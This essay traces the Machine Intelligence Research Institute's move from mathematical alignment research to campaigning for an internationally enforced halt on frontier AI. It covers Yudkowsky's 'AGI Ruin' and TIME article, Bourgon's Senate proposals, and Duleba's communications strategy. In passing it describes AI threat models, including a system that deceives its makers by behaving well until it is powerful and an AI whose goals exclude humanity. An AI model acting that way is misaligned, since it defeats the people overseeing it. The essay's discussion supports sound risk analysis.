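# The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Turn to Advocating an International AI Shutdown

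## What MIRI was before 2023

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its main work, and it now asks governments to stop the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the training runs that produce them) worldwide. For most of its history, it had worked on a technical question, which MIRI (2024) described in a year-end status update as, roughly, how anyone could build AI far smarter than humans without causing a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

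That question is usually called alignment, a term for both the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend and the research on it. The problem matters most for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at essentially every cognitive task. *The Problem* (2024), a long statement of MIRI's position, says that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. MIRI did not hold this view when it was founded.

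### From building AI to aligning it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then studied how to make such a system behave well, which he called the Friendly AI problem, and concluded that the assumption was wrong. The institute began working on alignment around 2003.

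From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI put most of its effort into building communities of people who cared about risks to human survival and wanted to reason well about them. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and taught methods for clearer thinking, which it called rationality. *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) reported that Singularity University had acquired the Summit and that the rationality training now had its own organization. MIRI also decided to spend much less on public outreach. It doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and it thought that institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, which were taking up the same work, had a prestige it could not match. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (MIRI, 2014) went further and left most outreach to those institutes, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell.

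So the organization that now campaigns for public attention had spent years deliberately leaving that work to others.

### Agent Foundations

MIRI spent the time on mathematics. It divided the alignment problem into mathematical questions that could already be stated clearly and philosophical ones that could not, such as what human values are. It chose the mathematical questions partly for the practical reason that mathematicians could work on them without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. MIRI noted with some pride that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on one draft result within hours of its appearance.

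One of these problems, the Löbian obstacle, illustrates the work. An AI that redesigns itself only when it can prove the change is safe has to trust its successor's reasoning before approving it. If the successor uses the same axioms, the AI must in effect prove that whatever those axioms prove is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that a consistent set of axioms of this kind cannot prove this about itself in general. The AI could then approve only successors that reason from weaker axioms than its own, and the axioms would get weaker with each generation. An AI that relies on proof to improve itself safely therefore needs a way to avoid this limit.

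In 2014 MIRI gathered problems like this into a research agenda called Agent Foundations. They all concerned what MIRI calls embedded agency. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about and much smaller than that world. It has to reason about itself, and its parts may work against each other. Textbook theory usually treats an agent instead as a player outside a game, who knows the rules and affects the board only through legal moves. MIRI wanted a mathematical account of reasoning that would hold for an embedded system. Its best-known result, from 2016, was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

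This research was of no use to working engineers, and MIRI did not claim it was. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, described its purpose as "deconfusion" in *2018 Update*, a text produced jointly with MIRI's staff. He meant reaching the point where one can think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Yudkowsky compared the situation to trying to land a rocket on the Moon before anyone has discovered calculus or Newton's mechanics, when a better engine would not help much. MIRI's account of how clearer concepts would be applied in an actual AI system remained vague, and donors also had doubts. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, gave MIRI $500,000 for a year's research but also set out several disagreements with the approach, as MIRI told its supporters.

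### The programme of 2017 and its failure

MIRI (2017) announced in a fundraising post that it would explore new research directions alongside Agent Foundations. These directions involved writing software and targeted the method developers use to make modern AI.

That method is gradient descent. A program repeatedly makes small adjustments to the many numbers inside a neural network so that its outputs score better on some measure. Nobody has to understand what the finished network computes. Soares compared this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures that use birth control. Training could similarly produce a system whose goals matched the target only under training conditions. MIRI hoped to replace gradient descent, and looked for a way to build optimizing systems that would be as widely applicable but would let people see what a system was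 reasoning about and aim it deliberately. The new method did not need to be as fast, and Soares conceded that its algorithms would not be able to sort cat pictures any time soon. He thought good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the work, whereas Agent Foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician.

MIRI kept most of this research private. Soares's main argument was that an insight into alignment might also help others build more powerful AI, and that nobody could tell beforehand which insights would. He gave two examples from the history of mathematics. Interval arithmetic, which tracks upper and lower bounds on a calculation, makes results more trustworthy but not faster, so publishing something like it would be harmless, whereas probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning. He added that researchers thought more freely when they knew their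 ideas would stay private. He acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, reduce outside criticism, and give donors little to judge it by. He also ruled out public persuasion again, saying that MIRI was "simply and only aiming to directly make research progress".

Two years later, Soares called the project off. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), published that December, he wrote that it had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. Part of the problem was that progress was too slow, given how soon he thought dangerous AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others looked for something new. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described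 the outcome more mildly, as less concrete progress than expected.

MIRI's other research continued. Scott Garrabrant, for example, worked on Cartesian frames, an attempt to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and world. Vanessa Kosoy worked on infra-Bayesianism, an approach to reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider.

The failure is limited evidence about alignment in general. MIRI had published so little of the programme that outsiders had no good way to tell which of Soares's three explanations was right, and only the second suggests that the problem itself is out of reach. In the discussion under MIRI's 2024 update, one reader objected that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and that this was a poor basis for despair. However, MIRI's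 leaders did not base their pessimism on this project alone. In the same 2020 post, they said that they were also pessimistic about most of the proposals from elsewhere in the field, and that losing faith in their own did not improve their opinion of the rest.

### Regrouping and the pessimistic essays

Between 2019 and 2023, MIRI's annual spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020 and was lowest in 2022, at $5.4 million. In 2021 and 2022 it looked for a better plan, argued with other researchers, and wrote down why its leaders thought the situation was so bad. Late in 2021, Yudkowsky called the outlook "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone.

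On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He meant its pessimism seriously, although the title was a joke. A reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarizes the post as three claims: that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible plan; that people should try to maximize the log odds of survival; and that the way to do so is to think of oneself as dying with dignity. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. On a logarithmic scale every doubling of the odds counts the same, so raising the chance of survival from one in a thousand to two in a thousand is worth about as much as raising it from one in a hundred to two in a hundred. By this measure, someone who expects to fail can still do measurable good. The reply accepts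 the first two claims for the sake of argument but objects to the third. Its writer found the mindset depressing and did not expect to do better work under it, but acknowledged that other people might respond differently.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022, gave the fullest argument, in a long numbered list, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, would kill everyone. He set a low standard for success: he would accept a powerful AGI that could do one enormously useful task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

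He thought that the field was far from meeting even that, and most of the list explains why. Engineers ordinarily learn from their failures, but there is no second attempt if a system able to kill everyone fails. Developers can safely train and correct a system only while it is too weak to do great harm, and they must then hope that its good behaviour carries over once it is strong. Some faults may not appear until then. For example, a system has to be clever enough to think of deceiving its makers by behaving well. Yudkowsky wrote that people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. His arguments rest more on general principles than on experiments, and how far readers believe them depends a good deal on whether they expect the step from safe to dangerous systems to be as abrupt as he did.

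The fourth item on the list, which matters most for what came later, is that people cannot just "decide not to build AGI". Yudkowsky's reasons were that the chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He guessed that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. He wrote that if all the large developers held back together, they would only gain time, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. His proposed solution was a "pivotal act", in which somebody would use the first powerful, aligned AI to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned one. His usual example was burning all the world's graphics processors, though he said he did not actually advocate this.

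Nine months before he publicly called for a worldwide halt, Yudkowsky was treating one as too severe a condition to plan around. The two positions are more compatible than they first appear. In 2022 he was arguing about how complete a halt would have to be, and MIRI kept the passage in a later edition of the essay on its site. In 2023 MIRI changed its estimate of whether governments might agree to a halt. Until then, MIRI says, the difficulties of reaching an agreement had looked so obvious that it had much more hope in a technical solution.

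Not everyone at MIRI was as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. When a colleague surveyed MIRI's researchers in 2021, only five replied, and they put the chance of disaster at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent.

### Shutdown, pause and incremental measures

Since 2023, MIRI has called for a shutdown, or halt, meaning an indefinite, internationally enforced stop to development towards superintelligence. The model for this was Yudkowsky's March 2023 *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which called for an indefinite, enforced worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. A pause is a stop of fixed or conditional length, such as the six months an open letter requested that same month.

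Incrementalists try to reduce the risk with partial measures while development continues. For example, a rule requiring outside auditors to test each new model before release is incremental because developers can still sell the models that pass and start on the next ones.

A shutdown and a pause can be hard to tell apart. MIRI would also lift its halt once people understood AI systems far better than they do now, and a pause with strict enough conditions could last just as long. People who call for a shutdown can also support smaller steps. If governments will not agree to a moratorium yet, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to halt dangerous development quickly later.

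That overlap makes it hard to say whether MIRI's turn created a lasting group of shutdown advocates, distinct from people who seek safety through partial measures, or only expressed more forcefully a worry that most AI safety researchers share. Five tests can settle this question.

1. **The camp has a demand that others reject.** If incrementalists would happily sign the same statement, it marks no division.
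2. **Organizations devote themselves to the demand.** A group that mentions a halt now and then among a dozen other proposals does not count for much.
3. **It has money it can rely on.** In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million, more than its other donors together, and it gave that money to an alignment research organization. Funders of research need not want to fund a campaign.
4. **Its supporters hold the position for years.** MIRI changed its own main line of work four times between 2003 and 2017, so nobody should take persistence for granted.
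5. **Its members choose differently on actual bills and company plans.** If they back the same laws as the incrementalists and give the companies' safety policies the same welcome, then the disagreement is about what to hope for, and it has little effect on what anyone does.

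## 2023: why MIRI turned to governments and the public

At the start of 2023, MIRI's leaders had no plan they believed in, but MIRI had begun to say openly what it thought. Writers outside the organization had been arguing since the spring of 2022 that companies should stop building towards AGI. In the comments under an announcement by MIRI (2023), one employee recalled that MIRI had joined them by late December 2022, mostly on principle and "for lack of any better ideas". MIRI became optimistic about policy during 2023, in good part because of how people responded when it spoke out.

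### From Bankless to *TIME*

In February the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless invited Yudkowsky to talk about ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than three months before. He was on sabbatical and said he felt burned out after twenty years on the problem. According to Bankless' *Full Transcript*, he was worried about the amount of money going into ChatGPT's successors, not about ChatGPT itself, which he thought was not clever enough to do anything very wrong. Asked how long people had, he said it could be three years or fifteen, and that he did not really expect it to be fifty unless some catastrophe set civilization back.

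One host asked why countries could not simply agree to be careful, since they had so far avoided destroying the world with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon by heaping up enough laundry detergent, smaller heaps produced gold, and nobody could calculate how large a heap would ignite the atmosphere. Governments would have to control detergent everywhere, including in countries whose rulers only wanted the gold. If every scientist calculated the same threshold, he thought, humanity might just manage it. With AI nobody can calculate the threshold, and he did not know how anyone would convince the politicians. If there was hope at all, he said, "it comes from a technical solution". He thought people who hoped for a political solution did not understand how easy it would become to destroy the world with AI.

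OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, were better than expected by some people at MIRI, who then thought it more plausible that developers could reach a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms. If existing methods need little more than extra computing power, large training runs are an obvious thing for governments to restrict.

The same month, an open letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatures, including Elon Musk's and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's. In his *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky argued that the letter asked for far too little and demanded an indefinite worldwide moratorium. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that allied nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear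 exchange" to prevent large training runs.

Critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. The post *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* reproduces his reply, in which he said that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that an honest advocate acknowledges the harm this can cause. He did not want anyone to use nuclear weapons first. He was concerned that a nuclear power outside the agreement might retaliate if conventional weapons destroyed one of its data centres. He accepted that striking a country that had never signed would be extraordinary, although Israel had bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. But he thought a plan that needed every country's consent was impossible. Gretta Duleba, who helped edit the article and later became MIRI's communications manager, called the wording about airstrikes a mistake because nobody had foreseen how readers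 would take it.

Yudkowsky also said he did not expect governments to adopt the policy, so he had not become much more hopeful between February and March. He had described what he believed survival would take and left others to decide whether to do it.

### A wider alarm

Harlan Stewart wrote in MIRI's newsletter that the article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and that a reporter raised it at a White House press briefing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed deep learning, the method behind modern AI, also warned publicly about the danger that year. MIRI considered their statements pivotal because many AI researchers had previously dismissed the subject. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction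 from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

MIRI saw all this as a shift in the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians are willing to discuss seriously. The May statement helped make extinction a respectable subject, but because it contained no policy, company heads were able to sign it and go back to training larger models. Their signatures therefore do not show support for a halt. The company heads were not willing to sign Yudkowsky's demand for a moratorium, made two months earlier.

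### New leaders, and an end to keeping quiet

In October MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer for about seven years, had become chief executive. He had worked there longer than anyone except Yudkowsky. Soares moved from executive director to president, and Yudkowsky became chair of the board. Bourgon had started in his new role on a trial basis in February, and MIRI made it official in June, so the change had begun before the *TIME* article appeared.

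Soares said the change largely formalized how MIRI already worked, since Bourgon had run it from day to day for years. But morale had also been low, and Soares had seen few hopeful paths. Bourgon was blunter, writing that Soares and Yudkowsky showed their despair openly, which was rough on an organization when it came from both its chief executive and its founder. Soares hoped Bourgon would make better use of the new political openings. MIRI said Yudkowsky's new position reflected the influence his views already had.

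MIRI also stopped keeping quiet about how powerful AI could become. The prevailing view there had long been that talking about this would only excite people into building AI faster. By 2023 many of the staff thought that AI development had drawn so much money and attention that silence no longer helped. Duleba, a former engineering manager at Google, said that MIRI was used to failing to persuade people in the technology industry and had wrongly assumed that everyone else would react the same way. Anyone could now try GPT-4 and see what it did. She wrote "I think it's time to freak them out" about friends and family who had not yet heard about the danger.

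MIRI could afford the change. Two large cryptocurrency donations in 2021 had helped build its reserves, which stood at about $20 million, or roughly three years' spending at its recent rate, so it did not have to find donors for a campaign first. But American tax law limits how much a charity like MIRI can spend on lobbying, and Duleba thought MIRI was unlikely to set up its own policy division. Instead, it advised allied groups such as the Center for AI Policy, which made the case to Congress.

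### What Bourgon asked of the Senate

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators invited Bourgon and fifteen others to a December forum on "doomsday scenarios". Schumer opened it by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", AI researchers' slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, while senators and their staff took notes. Bourgon said that MIRI would not have predicted this at the beginning of the year.

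In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, a written statement dated 29 November, Bourgon (2023) argued that developers would probably soon be able to build AI systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Bourgon argued that people would lose control of such systems if developers built them with their current understanding, and that the United States could act immediately to reduce the danger.

In the United States, Bourgon wanted a federal office with the power to license frontier AI development. In the meantime, he suggested, Congress could require companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce, and let the institute stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. President Biden's executive order of that October already required developers to report the tests they ran. Bourgon pointed out that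 it did not clearly require them to run any, so a company could avoid reporting dangerous capabilities by not testing for them. He also asked Congress to clarify when developers are liable for harm and to fund more research on testing.

Abroad, he wanted the United States to lead a coalition whose members would neither build smarter-than-human AI nor let anyone build it on their territory until there was a broad scientific consensus that it was safe. The members would use export controls to deny other countries advanced chips and the means of making them. Bourgon chose hardware as the point of control because computing power is the ingredient that developers find hardest to get. He therefore asked for:

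- a registry of advanced AI chips, with their location, owner, use and the size of the cluster they belong to;
- more money for the Department of Commerce to catch chip smugglers;
- a study of keeping powerful chips in large data centres where governments can enforce rules;
- research on how to check whether a given cluster is being used for AI development;
- work towards an alliance that would confine all frontier hardware to a limited number of monitored clusters, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

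Bourgon shared the aim Yudkowsky had set out in *TIME*, but he proposed to achieve it by keeping the chips away from countries outside the agreement, and he did not mention airstrikes. Most of the list would also suit an incrementalist, who expects development to continue but can still want mandatory testing, clear liability and a register of chips. Only the coalition's promise not to build requires a halt, and Bourgon presented the last item on the list as a way to keep the option of refusing dangerous AI. He did disagree with incrementalists about voluntary company policies. He named Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to how dangerous its models have become, and argued that such commitments were too immature to prevent a catastrophe and that the financial incentive to keep going was almost insurmountable.

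### Soon, and probably fatal

MIRI's case for a halt starts from the claim that AI smarter than people may be close. In the fall of 2023, it polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI, using the definition from a public forecasting question. The median answer was 9 years, and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one researcher who said 52. Guesses from a few colleagues with a similar outlook are poor evidence for any particular date, but MIRI's argument depends only on the claim that AGI might well be a few years off.

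MIRI expects AI progress to continue past the human level. Bourgon told the senators that once scientists automate a task such as chess, machines quickly and permanently become better at it than people. On Bankless, Yudkowsky gave the example of the board game Go. DeepMind went from competing with professionals to challenging the world champion in about a year, and later built a system that taught itself and passed the human level almost at once. Games are a favourable case for this argument because a program can play millions of them and always knows whether it has won, while science and politics have no such clear measure of success. The examples show that human ability is not a natural limit, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly AI would pass it in other fields.

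MIRI next argues that such a system, built with present understanding, would probably kill everyone. The Senate statement bases this on the fact that nobody really understands how trained networks work. Bourgon compared making them to growing something rather than building it, and quoted Hinton, who had made the same point on *60 Minutes*. Such a system might have goals that leave people out. Bourgon compared this to the mass extinction humans have caused over the last ten thousand years, without any hostility towards the animals, because human goals happened to conflict with theirs.

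A Bankless listener wondered why a superintelligence would not fly off and leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky agreed that it would spare people if it cared about them even very slightly. But he thought making it care a little was basically the same engineering problem as making it care completely, and that nobody could do either.

Many people who worry about AI find all this plausible but are much less certain of it. In the discussion under MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, one reader said he had been telling MIRI since 2011 that it was overconfident about solving alignment quickly, and that it now seemed overconfident about how hard alignment was. He put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about one half, counting the loss of most of the future's value as doom even if people survived. He still thought these odds were more than enough to justify something like a pause. If he is right,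 MIRI could be overestimating the risk considerably and still have a strong case for stopping, at least for a time.

### Whether alignment research could finish in time

MIRI thinks continuing alignment research is not enough, because researchers are unlikely to solve the problem before someone builds superintelligence. Bourgon told the Senate that alignment was probably solvable in principle but might take several generations.

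The reader who complained that only ten or twenty people had tried original approaches to alignment also gave reasons to expect a sudden advance. Late nineteenth-century physicists were so committed to the idea of absolute rest that they spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they supposed light travelled through. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity, but Einstein took the last step. A field can look stuck when the only problem is a wrong assumption its researchers share. Progress may then seem to come from nowhere, because the work looks odd to outsiders until it is finished. The reader thought that alignment might be in this position and that someone might solve it within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The remedy would be to support more people with different starting assumptions, but the reader worried that the field was moving towards policy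 and established research programmes instead.

The first reply to this comment called it great and agreed with most of it. In a related exchange, another reader feared that MIRI would lose its credibility, and be unable to switch to any other warning, if it put all its effort into saying that alignment is hard and the next few years then brought progress, or something that looked like progress. A MIRI employee accepted the risk, saying that if alignment turned out to be easier than MIRI had said, people should trust MIRI less on other subjects too and listen more to the organizations that had judged the difficulty better. The employee also noted that Soares had not flatly called alignment extremely difficult and that some colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares. But the employee was comfortable relying on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, and would be "much less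 gung-ho about government intervention" without it.

Politicians can find out that the problem is unsolved, that experts disagree on how to solve it, and that most leaders in the field see a serious chance of failure. In practice, MIRI did not need to persuade them that a solution was generations away, which they have no good way to check.

None of this rules out a sudden breakthrough, and MIRI's staff did not say that it did. But the objection is weaker as a reason to keep building. Its examples come only from fields where somebody eventually found the right idea. The search for the ether lasted for decades, longer than most of MIRI's researchers thought they had. A halt would also give people with unusual ideas more time to develop them. The objection is a stronger argument against MIRI's decision to put policy and communications ahead of research, since an organization that had supported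 odd theoretical work for years might have been a good place for the next attempt.

The essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* makes a different criticism, that a halt would damage alignment research itself. It says that before GPT-3 in 2020, the field had nothing like a general intelligence to study and spent its time on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. It uses MIRI as an example of how badly this went. If researchers learn about alignment mainly by working on ever more capable models, a halt may also stop them from learning. MIRI's own research record gives this argument some support. However, a ban on new large training runs would still let researchers study existing models, whose inner workings they understood very little in 2023.

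### Smarter people first

Soares and Yudkowsky believe that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability. They would first use the time to find ways to make people more intelligent, and then let those people work out alignment. MIRI's update mentions whole-brain emulation, also called uploading, which means copying a human brain into a computer in enough detail that it goes on thinking.

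Part of the reason is their low opinion of what present researchers can do. Another part is that some official must eventually decide when it is safe to end a halt, and MIRI doubts that regulators could tell. Yudkowsky had raised a similar difficulty on Bankless. He said that if he had power over the whole world for the 2020s, he would shut down the large computing clusters and gather brilliant scientists on an island to work on the problem, but most of them would produce nothing useful and government officials could not tell which ones were helping. Soares argued that enhancement largely avoids this trouble, because the risks are far lower and it is much clearer what success looks like. It might also bring many of the near-term benefits that people want from aligned AI. MIRI still wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually, and says it would be an enormous tragedy if that never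 happened.

Readers of the update doubted that enhancement would be quick or safe. One thought that repeated embryo selection would take decades or generations to work, and that gene editing and uploading were not feasible in the next few decades. Another replied that geneticists already knew enough variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points, though the gain in an adult would probably be much smaller. Others objected to uploading because whoever owns the server has absolute power over the person running on it, and because an upload that people keep speeding up and altering may become another superintelligence.

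Even on the optimistic view, an edited embryo needs twenty years or more to become a researcher. This helps explain why Yudkowsky saw a six-month pause as nearly useless and why MIRI wanted a moratorium with no end date. It also makes governments much harder to persuade, because they would have to uphold the agreement through many changes of leader while the future researchers grew up.

### The least bad chance

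MIRI's remaining option was politics, and it had evidence that it had misjudged people. Bourgon said he was heartened by the Senate forum, and Duleba said that seven months of media appearances and polling had shown that the public was far more willing to listen than MIRI had expected. This is reasonable evidence that people would hear the argument, but much weaker evidence that governments would act on it, since a senator can ask about doomsday without wanting to give up an industry his country leads.

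In its January update, MIRI said that policy efforts of this kind "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. To refute this argument, a critic has to show that another plan has a better chance, not just that a treaty is improbable.

MIRI also hoped that, even if politicians would not halt large training runs now, early work would create laws and precedents they might use after a major AI disaster that humanity survived. Yudkowsky had doubted this too. On Bankless he said that health agencies had learned very little from Covid, which had killed a million Americans, and that he expected superintelligence to kill everyone before weaker systems had killed a million people. If he was right, there might be no warning large enough to change a government's mind.

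Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had hired that year to manage its research, wrote in a note to the update that she disagreed with the choice of priorities. She accepted a short-term push on policy and communications but thought that MIRI's lasting advantage was in research. She argued that government advisers, regulators and the people who run AI companies needed technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, more than the public needed philosophical ones, and that regulators had no sound way yet to measure the risks they were supposed to limit. She expected persuading the companies and building a scientific consensus to achieve more over the next one to three years than hoping for substantial regulation.

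## 2024: the strategy of asking for a worldwide shutdown

MIRI explained its new strategy in two public documents. In the first, from January 2024, Bourgon ranked policy, communications and research by importance. In the second, from the end of May, Duleba described how MIRI would persuade people, under a first heading that read "The Objective: Shut it Down".

### Policy first, research last

MIRI's policy objective in its January update was to increase the chance that the major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt could end only once people understood AI better and could keep the systems away from malicious or careless users. Solving alignment would not meet the second condition, since a thief could copy a safe system and remove whatever made it safe.

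Communications work was mainly a means to the policy objective. Research came third, though Bourgon wrote only that policy and communications would "likely" be a higher priority, and said that the alignment programmes would continue and MIRI would expand its research team. By May the order was firmer, with Duleba placing policy, communications and technical governance research above technical alignment research. Technical governance research studies how governments could measure, limit and check on AI development.

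One reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of MIRI's update, asked how confident Bourgon was that an institute for foundational research could make a difference in policy. Another thought MIRI had demoralized young people who might have solved alignment. A third had also found the news demoralizing, but replied that people should do what they think works, rather than continue a project they have lost faith in so that others will try it. That is a fair defence of stopping the old work, but it doesn't resolve the first reader's doubt about policy, where MIRI had little experience.

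### Thiergart's alternative

Thiergart, the research manager who had dissented in a note to the January update, proposed an alternative to the order Bourgon chose. She wanted MIRI to hire more people to do experiments and to move its research towards questions that regulators needed answered, such as what a safety standard for AI should contain. She thought MIRI's experience with Agent Foundations could also help by supplying theoretical frameworks.

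Thiergart's priority for at least the next one or two years was to work out how to regulate AI by measurement. A rule might forbid the release of any model that scores above a set level on a test of dangerous abilities, but it would depend on how well the test measured those abilities. She wanted organizations outside the AI companies to help produce this knowledge. Otherwise the companies would supply most of the evidence for judging their own products.

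Thiergart and Duleba disagreed about whom MIRI needed to persuade. Thiergart wanted to win over researchers and company leaders, whereas Duleba did not expect to convince a large majority of recognized AI experts and did not think MIRI needed to. But in the discussion under the January update, a MIRI employee said that politicians cannot easily tell whether Yann LeCun, who dismisses the danger, makes more sense than Bengio, and called this a serious constraint. Politicians who cannot judge the arguments will probably ask what most experts think, which is a reason to favor Thiergart's approach.

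A reader of MIRI's June newsletter gave another reason to care about researchers' opinions. If the United States stopped AI development, countries such as the United Arab Emirates might quietly recruit its AI researchers, and those who thought MIRI had no credibility would be more willing to go. The reader complained that MIRI's paid staff were losing arguments to critics who posted in their spare time. Another reader thought MIRI should concentrate on newcomers, such as politicians and national security officials who had not made up their minds. This reader argued that they would enact any policy and had different questions from people who had argued about AI online for years.

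MIRI adopted part of Thiergart's programme. Its new Technical Governance Team wrote papers on testing AI systems and verifying international agreements, and answered official requests for advice. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported a submission to the White House budget office on how the government buys AI. The team also sent comments to the Department of Commerce on models anyone can download, and to the United Nations on its interim report about governing AI. In June it commented on draft risk-management guidance from the federal standards agency and on a framework proposed by four senators. However, Duleba did not include company leaders among her main audiences.

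### Duleba's plan for persuading governments

In MIRI's communications strategy, Duleba set the objective of convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Politicians form coalitions by trading concessions, and she expected these trades to weaken most AI safety laws until they did nothing useful. Compromise is often acceptable in other fields. A government that wants to double a tax but can only raise it by half still collects more money. But if MIRI is right about superintelligence, a halt that exempts one large developer may not save anyone.

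She therefore thought that politicians would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they came to believe that unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. In the meantime, she made what she called a less dramatic request, for the off switch, which would rely on international controls over computing power. This was MIRI's own compromise, and a politician who thinks a shutdown is unnecessary today can still support preparing for one.

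Duleba wanted to reach three audiences:

- **Policymakers and their staff**, because they can enact a halt.
- **The people who advise them**, because some policymakers cannot check MIRI's claims for themselves. She had most hope of advisers who think carefully about risk, particularly those with experience in national security.
- **The general public**, because elected politicians want to please voters. Even if MIRI's exact proposals were unpopular, she thought it helped to have people discussing them.

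Most of the material for these audiences would be introductory. MIRI would also keep arguing with technical readers, partly because they were its best advocates once convinced. Duleba also wanted people who could find MIRI's mistakes to hold it to a high standard.

Several people had told her that MIRI should be more diplomatic, and that she should stay within the range of respectable opinion and save her credibility for when she needed it. She refused for three reasons. First, many organizations already took the diplomatic approach, and many of their employees privately agreed with MIRI while publicly saying something weaker, so there was room for someone to speak plainly. Second, audiences were tired of political manipulation and could recognize it. Third, and most important to her, nothing short of the full message would move anyone to act as drastically as MIRI wanted. She accepted that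 some people might stop inviting MIRI to meetings, and that MIRI was new to this work and probably making mistakes.

The first reason suggests that the people who want a shutdown may not be a separate camp. If staff at other organizations agreed with MIRI and only softened their language, the division was mostly about tactics. But Duleba gave no names or numbers, and sympathy in a private conversation is easy to mistake for agreement. Someone can think AI may well kill everyone and still prefer audits to a worldwide ban.

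The third reason is hard to test in advance. Plain speaking had brought MIRI far more attention in 2023 than its leaders expected. It had not yet led to a law, and the diplomatic approach had not led to one that MIRI would consider adequate.

### Rock, wave and what MIRI left to others

Duleba divided MIRI's output into "rock" and "wave" content. Rock content is meant to stay useful for years, like a book or a website. Wave content responds to the news and soon goes out of date, like a television interview or a social media post. She imagined someone hearing about MIRI on a talk show, looking up its website, and subscribing to a newsletter that would keep reminding them of the subject.

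She admitted that these were standard tactics. She mapped the sequence to see where MIRI was losing people and found that almost every step needed work. MIRI would start with the rock content because she expected it to stay useful longest. It planned a new website for newcomers, a short popular book, and a detailed online reference for the complications that would not fit in the book.

MIRI would not organize protests or grassroots campaigns, which Duleba thought other groups did better, although some employees attended protests on their own account. She also left demonstrations of alarming AI abilities to others. She supported their efforts but argued that the abilities that most worried MIRI could not be demonstrated until it was too late to act. This leaves MIRI without the evidence that would most easily persuade a sceptic, who may reasonably doubt that weaker, earlier signs lead where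 MIRI expects.

MIRI would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous. Demand for his time and energy was already more than he could meet, and MIRI wanted another spokesperson. It also had trouble finding new writers, because each had to write excellent prose, reason carefully and agree with its views.

### Whether MIRI could afford to be wrong

Wei Dai, who had written a long list of ways AI could go wrong, was the reader who had warned that MIRI would lose its credibility if alignment appeared to make progress. He worried that most people could not tell real progress from false progress. If a company announced an impressive but worthless result, the public might stop listening to MIRI even if MIRI had been right.

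MIRI's employee accepted the risk and also replied that MIRI did not rely only on the claim that alignment is hard. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article and his short 2023 TED talk both mentioned that alignment was unsolved, but they made other points and did not explain exactly how hard he thought it was.

The employee then asked Wei Dai what else MIRI should emphasize. He suggested that people might not be fit to hold the power that aligned AI would give them, and that AI could become dangerously good at persuasion. He admitted he had little experience speaking to people outside his own circle.

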